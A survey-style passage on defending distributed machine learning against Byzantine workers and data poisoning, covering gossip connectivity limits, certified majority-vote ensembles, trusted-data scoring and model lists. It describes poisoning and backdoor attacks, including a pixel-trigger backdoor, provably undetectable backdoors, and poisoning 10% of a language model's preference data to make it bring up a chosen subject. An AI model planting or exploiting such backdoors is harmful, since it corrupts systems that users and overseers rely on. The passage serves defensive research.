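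A random sample can contain an unusually large share of attackers. With 100 nodes, ten of them Byzantine, and s = 15, a node may at some point in 200 rounds combine 16 models of which seven are false. The method still reached very high accuracy on MNIST in this setting. On CIFAR-10, with three Byzantine nodes out of 20, requesting six models per round worked as well as requesting all 19, and accuracy was close to 75%. In a simulation of only the sampling, with 100,000 nodes of which a tenth were Byzantine, 30 requests per node were enough to keep an honest majority in every sample for 200 rounds.

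El Mrini and colleagues prove convergence for non-convex losses, up to an error that depends on heterogeneity. However, their condition on the aggregation rule can hold only if fewer than one in eight of the models a node combines may be false. The MNIST test had up to seven false models out of 16, far outside that range.

In some networks, nodes can communicate only with fixed neighbours. They often use *gossip*, in which each node repeatedly moves its model a little towards its neighbours' models. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, show that the number of Byzantine neighbours b that an honest node can tolerate depends on how well the honest nodes are connected to each other. A guarantee based on connectivity requires

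$$2b < \mu_2$$

where μ₂ is the *algebraic connectivity* of the honest part of the network, a number that is small when a few links hold two halves together. If 20 honest nodes are all linked to each other, μ₂ is 20 and each can have up to nine Byzantine neighbours. This is the usual limit of fewer than a third. (Requiring only n ≥ 2f + 1 is possible with reliable broadcast, whereas here attackers can tell each neighbour something different.)

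If the 20 nodes are divided into two groups of ten, with each node linked to every other node in its own group and to one node in the other, then μ₂ is 2 and the condition allows no Byzantine neighbours. Suppose one group holds 0 and the other holds 1. A Byzantine neighbour of a node at 0 can send −1, which cancels the pull of the node's one link to the other group. The node can't tell which of the two neighbours is Byzantine, so the groups may never reach the same value. On a non-convex loss, they could then train in different valleys.

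Gaucher and colleagues also propose a practical rule that limits how far any neighbour can pull a node. The limit is the 2b-th largest difference between the node's model and its neighbours' models. The rule's guarantee requires 4b < μ₂, which in a fully connected network means that fewer than one node in five is Byzantine. On MNIST, the rule withstood an attack designed to push the two least connected parts of a network apart, while the same attack disrupted three other methods.

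Even with a good rule, Byzantine neighbours usually leave some lasting error. In *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) try to remove this error by identifying and disconnecting those neighbours. The nodes first train with an existing robust method. Each node then computes two gradients on separate halves of a reserved sample and sends both to its neighbours. Chance errors in the two gradients are independent, while a bad dataset shifts both in the same direction, and each node uses this difference to decide which neighbours to disconnect. The nodes then continue with ordinary decentralised training.

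If the detection succeeds, the gradient shrinks towards zero on non-convex losses as fast as it would without attackers. The analysis assumes that all honest nodes draw their data from one source, so it doesn't rule out cutting off an honest node with unusual data. It also treats a Byzantine node as one whose data come from a different source. Detection happens only once, so the guarantee doesn't cover a node that behaves honestly until then and attacks later.

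## Judging models by their predictions

The methods described so far combine vectors of parameters or gradients. A server can instead keep every finished model, run all of them on each new input, and return the label that gets the most votes. It then never has to compare the models' parameters.

In the earlier example with two honest networks that compute |x|, a single false model made the coordinate-wise median useless. Voting on outputs avoids this. For x = −3, both honest networks output 3 and the false one outputs 0, so the right answer wins two to one.

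Models at different minima can make the same predictions. Even if 100 workers' models reach 100 different minima, all of them may label the same photograph a dog.

### How many false votes a label can withstand

Suppose 100 workers each train a model alone. If all of them are honest, 62 models label an image A, 30 label it B, and eight choose other labels. A malicious worker does the most harm by moving a vote from A to B, which cuts A's lead by two. If n_A and n_B are the votes for the leading label and the runner-up, f malicious workers can't change the result as long as

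$$n_A - n_B > 2f$$

A leads by 32 votes, so 15 malicious workers can't change the label, though they can narrow the result to 47 votes against 45. Sixteen could force a tie.

Up to f of the votes a server receives may be false. Correcting them would change the lead by at most 2f, so if the observed lead is larger than 2f, the same label would have won if every worker had been honest. Otherwise, the server can decline to answer.

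Researchers call this kind of guarantee a *certificate*. It holds for any loss, convex or not, and for any attack, however well coordinated. It requires only that each malicious worker control at most one vote, which is true when workers train separately. The number of malicious workers it tolerates depends on how well the honest models agree on each input. If all 100 agree, the label withstands 49 malicious workers, but if they split 52 to 48, it withstands only one.

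*Certified accuracy* at f is the share of test inputs for which the vote is correct and the winning label's lead is large enough to withstand f malicious workers. Whatever those workers do, accuracy on the test set can't fall below this figure.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) applies the idea to a single dataset into which an attacker may insert false examples. A hash function assigns each example to one of k parts based only on that example's content, so other examples can't affect where it goes. The server trains one classifier on each part, and the classifiers vote. Adding or removing an example changes only one part and therefore at most one vote. Altering an example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition.

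Training has to be deterministic, because otherwise a classifier's vote could change even if its data did not. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each part and fix the random seeds.

With k parts, no label can withstand more than k/2 changes. Using more parts raises this limit but leaves each classifier with less data. The last column of the table gives the number of added or removed examples at which certified accuracy is still 50%.

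| Dataset | Parts | Average examples per part | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

On MNIST, 3,000 classifiers that are each wrong half the time still reach 93% accuracy by majority vote, because their mistakes are spread over many wrong digits. On CIFAR-10, a harder task, the harm from having less data for each classifier outweighs the benefit of more votes.

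The certificate treats a classifier as lost once its part of the data contains one false example, so it also holds if an attacker controls the whole classifier. The first row therefore also describes 1,200 workers that each hold 50 images from a common source and train alone with non-convex losses. For half of the test images, the vote would be correct whatever any 448 of the workers (37%) sent.

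This holds only if each part contains one worker's data. If the server instead pooled the workers' examples and split them by hash, one worker with 50 false images could spoil up to 50 classifiers.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains stronger certificates by using each example in several classifiers, in a fixed pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs at least s clean examples to predict accurately, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only about N/s false ones. Splitting the data into N/s parts comes within a constant factor of that limit if the learner is as data-efficient as possible, so partitioning with such a learner is close to the best possible defence if the conjecture is true. Ordinary neural networks may not be that data-efficient.

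### Groups of workers

Individual workers may have too little data to train a useful model. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) introduces *ensemble federated learning*, in which small random groups of workers each train a model together and the server takes a vote among the groups' models. Within a group, the server can use plain averaging, because the certificate already treats any group with a malicious member as compromised.

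If groups have k of the n workers, the share of all possible groups with at least one malicious member is

$$1-\binom{n-f}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

and the leading label must be ahead by more than twice this share of the votes. With 1,000 workers, groups of ten and 20 malicious workers, the share is 18.4%, so the lead must exceed 36.7% of the votes.

Training a model for every possible group of workers is infeasible, so the server trains models for 500 random groups and estimates how the rest would vote. On MNIST, certified accuracy was 88% with 20 of the 1,000 workers malicious. Plain averaging over all workers had a certified accuracy of zero with even one malicious worker. Without an attack, however, the single model trained by plain averaging was more accurate than the vote.

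The ensemble's certified accuracy fell to zero at 61 malicious workers. With 67, more than half of all possible groups would contain an attacker, so no certificate would be possible. The difference comes from sampling, because even if all 500 models agree, the server can be confident only that at least 96.8% of all possible groups would give the same prediction.

Random groups also overlap. In this experiment each worker belongs to five groups on average, so one attacker can spoil several votes. One version of *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by hashing each worker's identity to place it in exactly one group. The simple rule of a lead greater than 2f then applies again, with no estimation. With 1,000 workers in 500 groups, certified accuracy on MNIST was 81% with 100 malicious workers. The overlapping groups offer no guarantee against that many. Workers must not be able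 to change their identities or enrol under many names, because either would let an attacker reach more groups.

### Groups when workers hold different data

Random groups work less well when workers hold different kinds of data. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) studies an extreme case with 100 workers, each of which holds images of only two of the ten digits. A random group of about five workers may include no worker with images of 7s, and its model will misclassify every 7. Grouping similar workers is even worse, since each model learns only two digits. On MNIST, with 50 training images per worker, that arrangement reached 26.7% accuracy without an attack.

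CARVY-FL does the opposite and groups workers with different data. Each worker trains briefly and sends its update, and the server clusters the updates to guess which workers have similar data. It then builds groups with one worker from each cluster, so that each group covers all ten digits. In the same test, CARVY-FL and random groups both reached about 90% accuracy without an attack. CARVY-FL kept certified accuracy above 80% with up to five malicious workers, while random groups did so with up to two.

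Those figures come from training with honest workers only, so they don't capture a weakness that the clustering creates. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious worker can send a false update to influence which cluster it joins. Since the server clusters all updates together, a false one might also move honest workers to other clusters. One attacker could then change several votes, not just the one assumed in the certificate.

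### Outputs other than labels

*Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies group voting to agents that choose actions. When the possible actions form a short list, such as up, down, left and right, the server takes a majority vote. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, the server takes the geometric median. Like combining model parameters under a non-convex objective, this can turn good choices into a bad one. If half the models steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, a value in between may hit it.

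Language models can vote on each next token (a word or piece of a word). *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tests this with 20 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model, each trained on a different part of a dataset of human preferences. The attack manipulated 10% of the dataset to make the model bring up a chosen subject. When the subject was Starbucks, the attack succeeded 24.3% of the time against a single model and 1.56% of the time against the vote. If the manipulated examples reached most of the 20 parts, a certificate that assumes the attacker controls every model trained on an affected part would have guaranteed nothing, so voting can work much better in practice than its worst-case guarantee implies.

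### The price of a certificate

A vote among 500 models requires running all 500 for every prediction, which is practical for digit classifiers but not for large language models. The server also ends up with a collection of models instead of one.

One could train a single model on examples labelled by the collection. If the training set includes only examples whose vote lead exceeds 2f, every label is the one the collection would have given without attackers. Attackers could still influence which examples are included, so the new model's own predictions would not be certified.

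Small datasets limit the number of votes. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), a study of networks that learn from linked data, labels and links are so scarce that a defence against attacks on both can split the data into only about ten parts. With so few parts, simple partitioning gives hardly any protection against even one false label or link.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, question whether the training data needs to be split into many parts. The usual certificate assumes that one false label can change a classifier's vote. They instead calculate how many false labels each classifier can withstand. In one test on CIFAR-10, a vote among ten classifiers typically withstood 219 false labels, compared with 173 for a vote among 1,000.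 In several other tests, a single classifier trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than the vote.

The calculation is exact for infinitely wide networks but only approximate for real ones. It also assumes that attackers change only labels. But a Byzantine worker can replace its entire model, so the pessimistic assumption is the right one for votes among workers.

A certificate of this kind guarantees that a limited number of malicious workers can't change a label, but not that the label is correct. If 95 of 100 honest models mistake a husky for a wolf, the vote still certifies "wolf" against 44 malicious workers. To measure how often this happens, the server needs correctly labeled examples.

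### Scoring updates on trusted data

A server with trusted examples can use them during training as well. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno*, use them to score every gradient the workers send. Let F_r be the average loss on a few fresh examples, which the server draws only after the gradients arrive so that attackers can't tailor their messages to them. The score of a gradient g is

$$F_r(w)-F_r(w-\gamma g)-\rho\|g\|^2$$

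The first two terms measure how much a step along g would lower the loss, and the last is a small penalty for long gradients. The server discards the b lowest-scoring gradients, where b must be at least f, and averages the rest.

Suppose five workers train on the W-shaped loss from w = 0.5, and three of them are malicious. The honest workers send −1.4 and −1.6, and the malicious ones all send 1.5. The median is 1.5, which would move w towards the hump. With a step size of 0.1, ρ = 0.0005 and a test loss that matches the true one, the honest gradients score 0.213 and 0.243, while the false ones score −0.209. With b = 3, the server keeps the two honest gradients despite the malicious majority, because it uses its own test loss to check which direction is downhill.

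Zeno needs only one honest worker, provided the server knows an upper limit on the number of malicious ones. For smooth losses, including non-convex ones, Xie and colleagues prove that after T steps the average squared gradient is at most

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt T}+\frac{2(b-f+1)(n-f)\,\sigma^2}{(n-b)^2}$$

where σ² is the variance of an honest gradient and C is a constant. The second term doesn't shrink with more steps. With 20 workers, 12 of them malicious, it is σ²/4 if the server discards exactly 12 gradients and 5σ² if it plays safe and discards 16. As with the median, this doesn't guarantee a good minimum.

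The bound doesn't depend on the number of test examples, and Xie and colleagues conclude that in theory one is enough. But the proof wrongly assumes that the selected gradients are independent of the examples the server used to select them. Suppose the loss is (w − z)²/2, where z is equally likely to be −1 or 1, so the expected loss is lowest at w = 0. At w = 0.5, an honest worker with plenty of data sends a gradient of 0.5 and a malicious one sends −2. If the server's single test example has z = 1, the false gradient scores higher, and if it has z = −1, the honest one does. With a step size of 0.1, w rises by 0.2 half the time and falls by 0.05 the other half, so on average it moves away from the minimum. With 100 test examples, the server would almost never select the false gradient at w = 0.5.

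Xie and colleagues found that Zeno worked with very small test samples. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 20 workers and four test images per step. When 12 workers sent reversed gradients, Zeno was the only method that didn't fail badly, and it also did much better than the median and Krum when 12 workers used false labels. With eight malicious workers, it worked with just one test image per step. However, none of these attacks was designed to exploit the scoring.

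Training with Zeno also progressed reasonably well when workers held different data, although false gradients were harder to recognise. In those tests the server could access the whole dataset, which is possible when it distributes the data to the workers but not when the data are private.

### A list of models instead of one

If most workers are malicious and the server has no data of its own, it can't know which workers to believe. Liu, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *LiD-FL*, therefore have the server keep a short list of models, at least one of which should be good. Each honest worker then tests the models on its own data and uses the one it prefers. In each round of training:

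1. The server sends a random model from the list to a random worker.
2. The worker trains the model further and returns it, and the server adds the result to the list.
3. Every worker votes for the model with the lowest loss on its own validation data.
4. The server deletes the model with the fewest votes.

A list of q models is long enough if q is at least 1/h rounded down, where h is the honest share of the workers. Suppose 40 of 100 workers are honest and the list has two models, so there are three candidates after step 2. If all the honest workers vote for the same candidate, the other two share 60 votes. At least one of them gets no more than 30, so the honest workers' choice survives.

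Training is slow because a round makes reliable progress only if the server picks both the best model and an honest worker. With 40% honest workers and a list of two models, this happens in one round out of five. With 20% honest workers and a list of five models, it happens in one out of 25.

The convergence proof covers only strongly convex losses and workers whose data come from the same source. It also requires accurate tests. With 40% honest workers and a list of two, each test must come within a set margin of the true loss at least 94% of the time. A wider margin leaves a larger final error.

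Liu and colleagues also tested the method on neural networks, where the proof doesn't apply. The table shows accuracy on FEMNIST with 35 workers, 60% of them malicious. LiD-FL's accuracy is that of the best model on the final list.

| Attack | LiD-FL | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median | Averaging with a length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed updates | 73% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| "A little is enough" | 72% | 1% | 1% | 5% |
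| False labels | 72% | 14% | 33% | 6% |
| Random noise | 71% | 34% | 19% | 78% |

In these tests the malicious workers always voted for the worst model. When they instead voted at random for any model except the best one, accuracy under the "a little is enough" attack fell to 60%.

The medians failed, as expected, because they are not designed for a malicious majority. The more important result is that honest workers could recognise a good model by testing it, even on a non-convex loss. But honest workers with different data may prefer different models and split their votes, a case Liu and colleagues leave to future work.

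### What a test can miss

Small test sets give imprecise results. If a model is right 90% of the time, its score on 100 test images will typically be off by about three percentage points. So 100 images are enough to reject a gradient that ruins the model, but too few to detect one that makes it slightly worse.

Test data must also resemble the data the model will be used on, which Liu and colleagues note can be hard to arrange. Suppose a server's test images include no 7s. An honest worker that holds only 7s will send gradients that barely reduce the test loss, and Zeno may discard them. A malicious worker will score well if its gradients make the model misclassify 7s but improve it on other digits.

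Rare failures are even harder to find. If a model misbehaves on one input in 10,000, a test on 1,000 random inputs has a 90% chance of missing the failure. The server would need about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

Random testing is practically useless against a backdoor, because ordinary inputs don't contain the trigger. In the attack that Nakada and colleagues tested, a three-by-three square of bright pixels in the corner of an image made the model read any digit as 0. With a single shared model, one to three malicious workers out of 100 were enough to make this work almost every time. A more systematic search can't solve the problem in general. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient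 test can detect.

A vote on labels can defeat a backdoor without detecting it. The trigger doesn't affect models from honest workers, so they can outvote the others on an image that contains it. The server can check whether the winning label's lead exceeds 2f without knowing what the trigger is. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this protection assumes the trigger works only on models with poisoned training data. That assumption can fail, because some changes to an image also cause honest workers' models to misclassify it.

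The protection also ends once attackers control enough votes. Nakada and colleagues spread the malicious workers across as many of CARVY-FL's 20 groups as possible. With eight malicious workers, the backdoor succeeded far less often than with random groups. With ten or 11, enough to reach half the groups, it sometimes succeeded more often than with random groups, because random assignment put some attackers in the same group and so gave them fewer votes.
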